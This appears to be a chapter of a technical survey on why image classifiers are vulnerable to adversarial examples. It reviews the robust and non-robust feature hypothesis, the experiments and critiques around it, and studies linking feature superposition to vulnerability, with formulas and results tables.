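The main rival to the theorems about random and trained networks attributes adversarial examples to the data rather than to a network's weights. In this account, photographs contain patterns that help predict the class but that a tiny change to the image can reverse. Standard training uses these patterns because its objective rewards anything predictive.

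### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues illustrated the idea with an artificial task in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018). The class $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first input equals $y$ with probability 95% and $-y$ otherwise. Each of the other $d$ inputs is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of $\eta y$, where $\eta$ is small.

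With $d = 900$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the sign of a single weak input matches the class only 54% of the time. But the average of all 900 has a mean of $0.1y$ and a standard deviation of 1/30, so its sign is correct 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for the reliable input. The most accurate classifier adds up the log odds from all the inputs. The reliable input contributes $\ln(95/5) \approx 2.9$, while the weak inputs together contribute 18 on average.

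An attacker who can change each input by 0.2 can move the average of the weak inputs from $0.1y$ to $-0.1y$. A classifier that relies on this average is then right only 0.1% of the time. The same attack changes the reliable input from 1 to 0.8 at worst, so a classifier that uses only its sign keeps its 95% accuracy.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can be both very accurate and robust on this task. The attack makes the weak inputs look exactly like those of the other class. An attacked example whose reliable input is correct therefore looks like a natural example of the other class whose reliable input is wrong. Such natural examples make up 5% of the data, so a classifier with 99% accuracy can mislabel at most a fifth of them. It therefore labels at most a fifth of the matching attacked examples correctly, which limits its robust accuracy to at most 19%.

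They also proved that the training objective affects robustness. With slightly more informative weak inputs, a linear SVM that minimizes the standard loss has over 99% accuracy on clean examples but less than 1% under attack. An SVM that minimizes the adversarial loss relies on the reliable input and has 95% accuracy in both cases.

It is debatable whether this attack leaves the true class unchanged. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) argues that the attack does not produce proper adversarial examples under the paper's definition. In the numerical example, a typical attacked input has log odds of about −15 for its original class, even if its reliable input is correct, so someone who knew the exact distribution would give that class a probability of about 3 in 10 million. The model is a sensible account of adversarial examples only if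 the reliable input represents what people see, and what people see defines the class.

Yang and colleagues measured a separation between image classes that is evidence against an unavoidable conflict between accuracy and robustness. This separation matters less for explaining why networks are fragile because, as Tsipras and colleagues noted, networks might rely on fragile patterns even if a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists.

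### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, turned the model into a hypothesis about real images. They define a feature as any function $f$ from inputs to real numbers, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. For two classes:

- A feature is $\rho$-useful if $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)] \ge \rho$ for some $\rho > 0$.
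- A useful feature is $\gamma$-robustly useful if $\mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta} y f(x + \delta)\big] \ge \gamma$ for some $\gamma > 0$, where $\delta$ ranges over the allowed perturbations.
- A useful, non-robust feature is $\rho$-useful for some $\rho$ clearly above zero but is not $\gamma$-robustly useful for any $\gamma \ge 0$.

In the example with 900 weak inputs and perturbations of 0.2, the values are:

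| Feature | Usefulness | Usefulness under attack |
|---|---|---|
| the reliable input | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| one weak input | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| average of the weak inputs | 0.95 | −0.95 |

Standard training takes only the first column into account. Adversarial training also penalizes features that do badly in the second.

Ilyas and colleagues worked out the effect of adversarial training exactly for two normally distributed classes with means $\pm\mu$ and the same covariance. The most accurate linear classifier weights each uncorrelated input by its mean divided by its variance. Suppose one input has a mean of ±1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and another has a mean of ±0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.01. The weights are then 4 and 500, accuracy is essentially 100%, and the boundary is only 0.058 away from the class means in l2. Training against small l2 perturbations keeps the means but replaces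 each variance $\sigma^2$ with

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2} + \frac{1}{\lambda} + \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda} + \frac{\sigma^4}{4}}$$

where $\lambda$ falls as the allowed perturbation grows. At $\lambda = 100$, the weights become 3.7 and 4.5. The boundary is now 0.67 away, and accuracy has dropped to about 98%.

This resembles boundary tilting, in which a classifier also puts a large weight on an input that hardly varies, except that here the input predicts the class. The definition of a non-robust feature covers both cases. The tilted score $x_1 + 100x_2$ from the earlier example is useful and non-robust, although $x_2$ contains no information about the class. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, called the definition vacuous because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all natural data. Ilyas and colleagues accepted that their definition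 allows such combinations, but argued from their experiments that these can't be the whole explanation.

### Removing non-robust features from the training set

Their first experiment changes the data and leaves the training method alone:

1. Train a network adversarially on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image $x$, start from another training image chosen at random. Adjust its pixels by gradient descent until it produces nearly the same values as $x$ in the network's last hidden layer.
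3. Give the result the label of $x$, and train a new network on these images in the standard way.

The starting image has nothing to do with the label, so patterns that the robust network ignores should no longer predict it. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a standard network in step 1. They tested the new networks on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, l2 size 0.25 | Robust accuracy, l2 size 0.5 |
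|---|---|---|---|
| standard, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| standard, images built with a standard network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| standard, images built with a robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

Changing only the data made standard training produce a much more robust network. New networks with different architectures gave the same results, so the construction doesn't just encode the first network's weights in the images.

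However, the robustness does not extend to perturbations of the usual size. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with l-infinity attacks in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. At 3/255, the network trained on the robustified images had 42.2% robust accuracy, compared with 3.7% for a standard network. At 8/255, it had only 2.0%, while an adversarially trained network had 61.6%. They then used the new network to build a second set of images by the same procedure. These looked like those built with a standard network, which suggests that the new network was again using non-robust features. Since a robust feature can itself be made up of non-robust ones, a training set can't guarantee that a network will use it in its robust form.

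### Labeling perturbed images with the target class

The second experiment asks whether adversarial perturbations contain anything that is true of natural images:

1. Train a standard network on CIFAR-10.
2. Choose a target class $t$ for each training image. In the random version, $t$ is drawn at random. In the deterministic version, it is always the next class in the list, so every cat gets the target "deer."
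3. Use PGD to find a perturbation of l2 length at most 0.5 that makes the network output $t$.
4. Label the perturbed image $t$, and train a new network from scratch on these pairs.
5. Test the new network on clean images with their correct labels.

To a person, the deterministic training set is entirely mislabeled. Ilyas and colleagues also ran the experiment on a subset of ImageNet, with its classes merged into nine groups:

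| Training set | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on clean ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|
| original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| deterministic targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet figures are harder to interpret because 118 of the 203 classes that were merged are dog breeds. A network that always answered "dog" would score 58%, although neither relabeled training set encourages that answer.

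If a network trained on the deterministic set learned what a person sees, it would label clean cats as deer and score close to 0%. If it learned patterns that occur only in perturbations, it would do no better than guessing. The trained network reached 43.7%, so it must have learned something from the perturbations toward "deer" that also occurs in photographs of deer.

The tilted classifier, $x_1 + 100x_2$, would fail this test. Attacks on it change almost only $x_2$, so a new classifier trained on the relabeled examples could learn $-x_1$, which is wrong on every clean example, or $x_2$, which is right half the time. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, the attack makes the weak inputs agree with the new label, while the reliable input contradicts it 95% of the time. The best classifier for the relabeled data would still be right on 99.4% of clean examples. The result is therefore evidence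 against the idea that attacks exploit only directions that carry no information about the class. This applies whether overfitting or the starting weights made the network sensitive to those directions.

When steps 1 and 3 used an adversarially trained network, the perturbations no longer changed the features that the network relied on. A new network trained on the resulting deterministic set scored 5.8% on clean images, compared with 43.7% when those steps used a standard network. When the next class in the list counted as correct, the score was 65.5%, compared with 16.2% in the standard case, so the new network had learned what a person sees.

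Ilyas and colleagues also used the experiment to explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. They trained five architectures on the deterministic set built with a ResNet-50. Adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50 more often fooled the architectures that reached higher accuracy on clean images. This would be expected if transfer occurs because different networks learn the same non-robust features.

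### Leakage and copying

In the random version, some of the accuracy may come from robust features. Suppose a feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Random relabeling removes its correlation with the label, but a perturbation toward "cat" raises it slightly and one toward "dog" lowers it. The new network can learn from the resulting correlation. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a linear classifier using only ten provably robust features. After training on the random set, it scored 23.5% on clean images, so robust features could account for a sizable part of the 63.3%. After training on the deterministic set, it scored only 6.81%, below chance. The deterministic version is therefore better evidence, even though its accuracy is lower.

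Another concern is that the new network might copy the old one. The old network gives nearly every perturbed image its new label, so an exact copy would fit the relabeled set almost perfectly and still score 95.3% on clean images. Eric Wallace raised a version of this objection, and Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses*. They agreed that the new network learns the old one's features, but argued that this would not help on clean images if those features did not generalize. Nakkiran's experiment is a useful check because its perturbations also fool the old network but lead to a very different result.

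### Perturbations that carry no useful feature

Nakkiran looked for perturbations that fool one network without looking like the target class to others. He trained ten more networks $f_i$ from different starting weights and minimized

$$L(f, x + \delta, t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x + \delta, y)$$

The first term pushes the attacked network $f$ toward the target class, and the second keeps the other ten on the correct class. He then repeated the deterministic relabeling experiment. In the table, "transfer" is the share of perturbations that also produce the target class in a new network. The last two columns describe a network trained on the relabeled images:

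| Attack | Success on $f$ | Transfer | Accuracy, correct labels | Accuracy, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, l-infinity | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, l-infinity | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, l2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, l2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's perturbations fool the attacked network almost every time, but a new network learns nothing useful from them. Fitting the old network's outputs is therefore not enough to recover the old network's accuracy. The new network recovers some of that accuracy only if the perturbations contain patterns that other networks also respond to. The table also shows that a new network doesn't always favor non-robust features. With ordinary PGD in the l-infinity norm, its predictions matched the shifted labels more often, and those labels follow what a person sees.

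He also built a dataset with no fragile patterns. The images are entirely black (−1) or white (+1), with random noise of up to 0.1 per pixel, and 10% of them have the wrong label. A linear classifier can resist changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. He trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including nearly all the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel was then enough to change its answer on almost every test image. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust. The fragility came from memorizing wrong labels, much as in Tanay and Griffin's experiment with noise images.

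Engstrom and colleagues accepted these results. They said they had never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features, only that fixing the "bugs" that cause the others won't be enough to make networks robust while they still rely on non-robust features. They added that Nakkiran's perturbations support their explanation of transfer, because the perturbations don't transfer and a new network learns nothing useful from them.

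### Features that depend on the training objective

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) questioned whether patterns that help only one kind of training should count as features of the data. They built robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 by matching hidden layers, as in the first experiment of Ilyas and colleagues. On each version, they trained an ordinary classifier and three self-supervised models, which learn without class labels, one by recognizing altered copies of the same image, one by filling in hidden patches and one by removing noise. They trained a linear classifier on each model's internal features and divided its accuracy by that of the same method trained on the original images. The lowest ratio among the four methods was 0.791 for the robust version and 0.307 for the non-robust one.

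They concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one training method. They also found that adversarial examples transfer poorly between methods. But they extracted the features from supervised classifiers, so the features unsurprisingly suit those classifiers best. Their result weakens the claim that the data alone determine which fragile patterns matter. It does not affect the explanation for supervised image classifiers, which most of this literature studies.

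### Why learning from perturbations works

A linear calculation shows how such small perturbations can outweigh everything a person sees in the image. Suppose that a two-class classifier uses as its weights the average of the $n$ training images, each multiplied by its label:

$$w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i x_i$$

An attack of length $\varepsilon$ toward the target $t_i$ adds $\varepsilon t_i \hat{w}$ to image $i$, where $\hat{w}$ is $w$ scaled to length 1. Training the same kind of classifier on the perturbed images and their new labels gives

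$$w' = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i t_i x_i + \varepsilon \hat{w}$$

If the targets are random, the images largely cancel in the first term, and its length is about $\|x\|/\sqrt{n}$. For 50,000 images with pixel values centered at zero and a standard deviation of 0.25, $\|x\| \approx 14$ and the first term has a length of about 0.06. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the second term is about eight times as long, and the new weights point within about 7° of the old ones. Each perturbation is tiny, but they all point along the same line and match the new labels, so they add up.

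In the deterministic version with two classes, $t_i = -y_i$ and the first term is exactly $-w$. The result is

$$w' = (\varepsilon - \|w\|)\,\hat{w}$$

If the two class averages are opposite each other, $\|w\|$ is the distance from each average to the boundary. An attack long enough to move the average example across the boundary therefore produces a new classifier with exactly the same boundary as the old one. A shorter attack produces the opposite of the old classifier, which would predict the shifted labels. This matches the control with an adversarially trained network, where perturbations of length 0.5 were usually too short and the new network learned the shifted labels.

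Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki proved in 2024 that networks with one hidden layer can also learn from perturbations, first for perpendicular training inputs and then, for very wide networks, without restrictions on the data distribution. The reason is the same as in the linear case. Training builds the weights, and hence the gradient, out of training inputs. An attack follows that gradient, so the perturbation contains a faint mixture of training images, weighted by class.

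So a successful relabeling experiment doesn't prove that the data themselves are fragile. With the ten perpendicular clusters from the section on feature averaging, the best classifier resists perturbations of up to 39.2, but the averaging network's boundary is only 17.5 away. By the formula above, relabeled perturbations of length 25 would teach a new averaging classifier the correct labels. Yet every cluster is easy to recognize robustly, and the fragile feature is a sum that the network itself formed. A successful experiment could also mean that perturbations exploit overlapping features inside the network, if different networks arrange those features in similar ways.

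### How often attacks use features

Crawford and colleagues measured how many adversarial examples are of each kind. For each CIFAR-10 network, they trained four more with the same architecture and method but different starting weights. They measured how much a perturbation changed the average output of the four, relative to the typical difference between clean images of the two classes. A value near 1 means that the other networks classify the perturbed image as a member of the new class. A value near 0 means that the perturbation exploits a weakness of the attacked network alone, which Crawford and colleagues call an adversarial bug.

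Other results also suggest that ordinary PGD examples differ from those made with Nakkiran's method. After small random crops, rotations and color changes, PGD examples kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time, while Nakkiran's examples went back to the correct label 85.7% of the time. A new network trained on relabeled PGD examples scored 62.0% in the random version of the experiment and 33.4% in the deterministic version, compared with 11.3% and 7.8% for one trained on Nakkiran's examples.

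The table counts successful PGD examples as bugs if their value is below 0.10:

| Perturbation limit (l-infinity) | Standard: robust accuracy | Standard: bugs | Adversarially trained: robust accuracy | Adversarially trained: bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | – | – |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | – | – |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 78.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 61.6% | 36.6% |
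| 16/255 | – | – | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 1.4% | 3.5% |

On standard networks, PGD finds many bugs among the smallest perturbations but almost none at the usual limit of 8/255. Yet Nakkiran's attack found non-transferable examples at that limit for almost every image, so bugs are not rare there. PGD misses them because it keeps lowering the loss until it runs out of steps, and with a larger limit it ends up using features that other networks share. The measure also counts any perturbation that transfers as a use of features in the data, although transfer can have other causes.

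Sharpness-aware minimization, which trains a network to keep a low loss when its weights change slightly, mainly affects the bugs. For attacks of size 1/255, it lowered their share from 64.3% to 27.8% and raised robust accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1%. But the average perturbation needed to change the features stayed at 0.013 per pixel, compared with 0.051 for an adversarially trained network. At 8/255, the usual attack size, robust accuracy was still only 0.6%, so removing bugs does little against such attacks.

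### Medical images and unmodified photographs

The relabeling result also holds for medical images. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, ran the random-target version of the experiment on five sets of small images, with perturbations of 4/255. Networks trained on the relabeled images scored well above chance on all five. With each class weighted equally, accuracy was 59.24% on tissue slides with nine classes and 81.62% on chest X-rays with two. Because the targets were random, leaked robust features may account for some of this accuracy.

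They also trained networks adversarially and compared them with standard ones on clean images and on images with added noise, blur and similar corruptions:

| Dataset | Images | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| tissue slides | clean | 88.55% | 76.08% |
| tissue slides | corrupted | 24.89% | 45.78% |
| retinal scans | clean | 82.90% | 72.60% |
| retinal scans | corrupted | 27.72% | 60.90% |

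We would expect this if standard networks gain accuracy from patterns that hold only under the conditions of the training data. On the chest X-rays, however, adversarial training did not improve accuracy on corrupted images.

In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether non-robust features also cause errors on unaltered images. They compared a standard ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 ImageNet images. Only the standard network classified 5,002 of the images correctly (10.0%), and only the robust network classified another 2,140 correctly (4.3%). Across 17 robust networks of several architectures, the share that only the robust network classified correctly ranged from 3.1% to 5.3%. The model of Tsipras and colleagues predicts both kinds of image, because the weak inputs occasionally point to the wrong class by chance.

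After fine detail was removed from the 2,140 images, the standard network classified 31.8% of them correctly. But pasting the fine detail from one of these images onto an image that both networks got right transferred the wrong label only 0.17% of the time. The detail misleads the network only in its original image, whereas a useful feature in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues has to work across many images. The set of affected images is also unstable, since cropping 2% from the edges removed 738 images from the set and added 873 others.

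Some of this may be ordinary disagreement between networks. Two standard networks trained from different starting weights also make errors on different images. And since the standard network already got all 2,140 images wrong, no change to them could lower its accuracy. The filtering results are therefore weaker evidence for misleading features than the relabeling experiments are for useful ones.

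### How this account relates to the ReLU account

The relabeling experiments mostly concern what a perturbation contains, while the theorems about ReLU networks mostly concern why such a small perturbation changes the score so much. Both accounts can therefore be true of the same network. On clustered data, the perturbation consists of real class patterns, and the network is sensitive to it because gradient descent averaged those patterns.

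They do conflict if either is presented as the whole explanation. Ilyas and colleagues argued against the linearity hypothesis of Goodfellow and colleagues on the grounds that some adversarial examples violate local linearity and that less linear classifiers are not more robust. Their robustified training set also shows that the same architecture and training method can give quite different robustness on different data, at least for small perturbations. The relabeling result does not require ReLUs either. The networks of Mouton and colleagues used swish, a smooth activation function, and the standard ones had an accuracy of at most 0.04% under attack.

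But the data can't be the whole explanation either. In Min and Vidal's experiments on clustered data, changing only the activation function made standard training produce a nearly optimally robust network. Engstrom and colleagues noted that only certain architectures might be able to learn the features that cause adversarial examples.

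## Experiments on interference between features

Another explanation for adversarial examples is the way networks store features. In this literature, a feature is any property of the input that a network represents, such as fur or a wheel, whether or not a small perturbation can reverse it. Researchers often assume that each feature has its own direction in a hidden layer. The layer's activation vector is then the sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. A layer with 512 units can have at most 512 perpendicular directions. If it stores more than 512 features, some of their directions must overlap, and an attacker may be able to exploit the overlap.

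### Three features in a plane

Superposition means storing more features than a layer has dimensions. Take three features with strengths $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ between 0 and 1, and give them directions of length 1 in a plane, 120° apart. The inner product of any two directions is −0.5. To read feature 1 back from the hidden vector $h = x_1 v_1 + x_2 v_2 + x_3 v_3$, take its inner product with $v_1$:

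$$v_1 \cdot h = x_1 - 0.5\,x_2 - 0.5\,x_3$$

The last two terms are interference. If only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, the three readouts are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, which recovers all three features exactly. If features 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, the readouts are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so half of each feature is lost. Superposition therefore works best when features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once.

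An attacker doesn't have to keep the input sparse. The gradient of the first readout is (1, −0.5, −0.5), which has length 1.22, compared with 1 if the directions didn't overlap. A perturbation of a given length can therefore change this readout 22% more.

The effect grows with the number of features per dimension. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, the overlaps between directions of length 1 have a root-mean-square size of at least 0.2, however the directions are arranged. Suppose every overlap is exactly 0.2 in size, with mixed signs, and each readout has a bias of −0.3 before its ReLU. One other feature at full strength adds at most 0.2 to a readout, and the bias removes it. Suppose feature 1 is absent, and an attacker changes each of the other 99 inputs by 0.05, up or down according to the sign of its overlap with feature 1. The contributions add up to 99 × 0.05 × 0.2 ≈ 0.99, so the output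 for feature 1 is 0.69 after the bias. If the signs of the changes were random, the total would typically be about 0.1, and the bias would remove it.

This is the same arithmetic that Goodfellow and colleagues used, in which many small aligned changes add up. Superposition adds a reason for a score to depend on so many unrelated inputs, since the network needs fewer dimensions when it lets them overlap.

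### The first toy models

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) was the first paper to test this idea. Its model compresses a list of features $x$ into a smaller hidden vector $h = Wx$ and reconstructs $x$ as $\text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$. Because the inputs are the features, the weights directly give the feature directions and their overlaps. Each stored feature has a direction of length about 1, so the number of features per dimension is roughly the sum of the squared weights divided by the number of hidden units.

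*Toy Models of Superposition* limited the l2 norm of perturbations to 10% of the average input norm. Gradient attacks worked badly on very sparse data because most ReLUs were off and passed no gradient, so the paper calculated the best attack on each output from the weights and kept the most damaging one. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. The paper notes that more data might not help, since a model fitted to unlimited sparse data would still use superposition.

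Elhage and colleagues also briefly tried adversarial training. It reduced superposition, but eliminating it required perturbations with 80% of the input's norm. They hesitated to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, since other theories explain these examples without it.

### Intervening on superposition and on robustness

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended these experiments with 100 features and 20 hidden units. They trained 30 models on data in which the share of features present ranged from 100% down to 10%. Sparser data led to more superposition. They attacked each model with one gradient step, after adding a little noise to keep the gradient from vanishing. They then compared its vulnerability with that of the model trained on the densest data, which had no superposition. Vulnerability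 rose with the number of features per dimension, with a correlation of about 0.99 under the calculated attacks of Elhage and colleagues.

Gorton and Lewis then trained new models on an equal mix of clean and adversarial examples. At a given sparsity, these models were less vulnerable and stored fewer features per dimension. They compared one standard model and one robust model in detail, and the average interference between features was about twice as high in the standard model. They described this as the first demonstration that robustness affects superposition, although Elhage and colleagues had already seen the effect in their brief trial.

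Sparsity is an imperfect way to control superposition because it also changes the data used to test the attack. Gorton and Lewis argued that this should work against their result, because fewer ReLUs are active when fewer features are present, which should make sparser models look more robust. The adversarial training experiment avoids the problem by comparing models at the same sparsity.

One result doesn't fit a simple link between superposition and vulnerability. Over a range of sparsity levels, the models store features in antipodal pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in exactly opposite directions. Vulnerability to the gradient attack drops in this range, even though the models still use superposition. Gorton and Lewis didn't explain the drop, but conjectured that some arrangements of features are easier to attack than others. In antipodal pairs, each feature overlaps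 with only one other, so an attacker can't add up small contributions from many features. The drop could also come from sparsity itself, which keeps rising over this range while the number of features per dimension barely changes.

Adversarially trained models were also often more robust than expected from their level of superposition. The number of features per dimension therefore doesn't fully determine how vulnerable a model is, even in the toy setting.

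### Which features adversarial training removes

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, repeated the toy experiment at four sparsity levels and found that adversarially trained models reduce superposition by storing fewer features. To find out which features they drop, Elimadi multiplied 30 of the 100 features by 6, making them "robust", and the other 70 by 0.2, making them "non-robust". Adversarial training removed exactly the 70 non-robust features at every sparsity level, while standard training removed none at the two highest levels.

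The construction makes this outcome almost inevitable. The perturbations were 10% of the average input length, or at least 0.9, while a non-robust feature is never larger than 0.2. An attacker could therefore erase or fake any of the 70 features with a fraction of the allowed perturbation, so storing them would have helped the model little.

Still, the experiment suggests another explanation for the link between robustness and superposition. Adversarial training may discard features because they are fragile to small input changes, as Ilyas and colleagues proposed, and the remaining features then need to overlap less. In that case, less superposition would be a side effect of robustness, and reducing the overlap alone might not make a network more robust.

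### Sparse autoencoders on ResNet-18

Nobody has a list of the features in a real image network, so Gorton and Lewis measured superposition indirectly. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn a set of directions and rebuild each activation vector from only a few of them. The autoencoders learned eight times as many directions as an activation vector has entries, and in the main comparison they could use 8, 16 or 32 directions per vector. Gorton and Lewis reasoned that more superposition should make activations harder to rebuild, because there are more features to learn and more of them are present at once.

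They applied this test to ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, one with standard training and the others with adversarial training against l2 perturbations of size 1, 3 or 5. More robust networks had lower reconstruction error. They also counted how many autoencoder features each image activated. In the last stage, PGD raised the average from 126 to 351, while the fast gradient sign method raised it only to 128. The setup is somewhat uncertain, because the paper gives the widths of the four stages as 256 to 2,048 channels, which match a ResNet-50. The stages of a ResNet-18 have 64 to 512 channels.

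Adversarial training might lower the reconstruction error by making activations less varied, though Gorton and Lewis could think of no cause other than less superposition. An autoencoder limited to eight directions could perfectly rebuild the activations of a layer that used only eight perpendicular directions, but not those of a layer that used 100 at once, even though features overlap in neither layer. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), also notes that confounds of this measure remain untested.

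Even with a perfect measure, the ResNet experiments couldn't establish the direction of causation, because Gorton and Lewis changed only the networks' robustness. They acknowledged this, and added that adversarial examples in real networks could have several causes and that their experiments can't determine how much each one matters.

### When adversarial training adds features

A different measure gives a different answer. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, also trained sparse autoencoders, but they counted features instead of measuring reconstruction error. If $p_i$ is feature $i$'s share of the total activation over many images, their effective number of features is

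$$F = e^{-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}$$

Under this measure, four features with equal shares count as 4, while four with shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% count as about 1.2. In toy models whose superposition is known, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the reference values.

If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should lower $F$ in every network. Bereska and colleagues found that it depends on how hard the task is for the network:

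- With two classes of MNIST or Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), adversarial training raised the effective number of features to as much as twice its original value. With all ten classes, it lowered the number by up to 60%.
- Networks with one hidden layer of 8 units lost features on every MNIST task, while those with 512 units gained features even with ten classes.
- In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their features, and the late layers ended up with as many as four times the original number. The late increase disappeared when the network was a quarter as wide.

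This result rules out the prediction that adversarial training always reduces the number of features. Bereska and colleagues concluded that it contradicts the hypothesis, but $F$ doesn't measure how much the feature directions overlap. A wide layer with spare dimensions can store more features and still keep them perpendicular, so an increase in features there is compatible with the hypothesis. Bereska and colleagues also warn that the counts depend on the quality of the autoencoder and are useful only for comparisons.

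The two ResNet-18 results may not conflict either. ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, is a far harder task than CIFAR-10, with ten, so the pattern in the smaller experiments would predict fewer features after adversarial training on ImageNet.

### A classification task with known features

The toy models above reconstruct their inputs and have no classes. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026), the revised version of *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), introduces a classification task instead. Each input number is evidence for one of $k$ classes, and the correct class is the one with the largest total. Adding up the evidence again after a perturbation shows whether the correct class has changed. The network compresses the input linearly into $m$ hidden dimensions,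 from which it computes the class scores. In this task, the hidden direction along which evidence for class $c$ enters is nearly the same as the direction $w_c$ used to compute that class's score.

The best l2 attack from class $a$ to class $b$ therefore changes the evidence for each class $c$ in proportion to $w_c \cdot (w_b - w_a)$. Take three classes in a plane, with $w_1 = (1, 0)$ and $w_2 = (0, 1)$, and consider an attack from class 1 to class 2:

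| Direction of class 3 | Best change to the evidence for classes 1, 2 and 3 | Effect on the score difference per unit of length |
|---|---|---|
| halfway between the other two, $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ | −1, 1, 0 | 1.41 |
| $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ | −1, 1, −1.41 | 2 |

In the first row, class 3 overlaps equally with the other two classes, so changing the evidence for it doesn't help the attacker. In the second row, lowering the evidence for class 3 also raises class 2 relative to class 1, and the boundary is 29% closer. Both networks store three classes in two dimensions, so the arrangement of the classes matters as well as their number.

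Perturbations found by PGD had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the formula. This agreement alone says little about superposition, since PGD should find roughly this direction in any linear network. The better evidence comes from changing the number of classes and dimensions. With as many dimensions as classes, the network learned perpendicular directions, and 1,000 attempts produced no input that changed the prediction while leaving the correct class the same. Robust accuracy at an attack size of 0.2 fell as the hidden layer became more crowded:

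| Hidden dimensions | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The added difficulty of having more classes can't account for the trend, because ten classes in five dimensions gave 87.2%, while eight classes in two dimensions gave 11.1%.

Another test forced one class's direction to stay perpendicular to all the others. Attacks between the remaining classes then left the evidence for that class unchanged.

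### Transfer between networks

Rotating all the directions in the hidden layer together leaves their overlaps unchanged, so two networks that differ only by such a rotation have the same best attacks. Stevinson and colleagues therefore expected attacks to transfer between networks that arrange their features similarly. They also expected the data to influence the arrangement, since a network does better if features that often occur together interfere little with each other.

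Networks were trained from different starting weights on three versions of the data. When the inputs were independent, the networks' arrangements of features varied from run to run, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. When classes occurred in pairs, 33% transferred. When each class was correlated with its neighbors in a ring, the networks learned nearly identical arrangements and 98% transferred. This suggests why attacks transfer only partially between real networks, which see similar data but may not arrange every feature alike.

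Image classifiers trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 also developed similar overlaps between class directions in each run, with cats closer to dogs, for example. But when Stevinson and colleagues started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, the arrangement of the classes varied randomly between runs. Measuring how well attacks transfer between those networks would directly test the explanation, since they should transfer poorly if the last layer's geometry is the main cause of transfer.

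### Changing the overlap in image classifiers

Gorton and Lewis wrote that they had no way to control superposition in real networks. Stevinson and colleagues could control it in one layer. They inserted a narrow layer of 2 to 10 dimensions just before the ten class scores of a vision transformer, and trained the whole network on CIFAR-10. In the table, "overlap" is the average absolute cosine between two class directions. The "match" is the correlation between an attack's effect on the scores of the other eight classes and the effect predicted from the overlaps. Both accuracy columns come from a separate set of training runs, and the attacks have an l-infinity size of 2/255:

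| Dimensions | Overlap | Match | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

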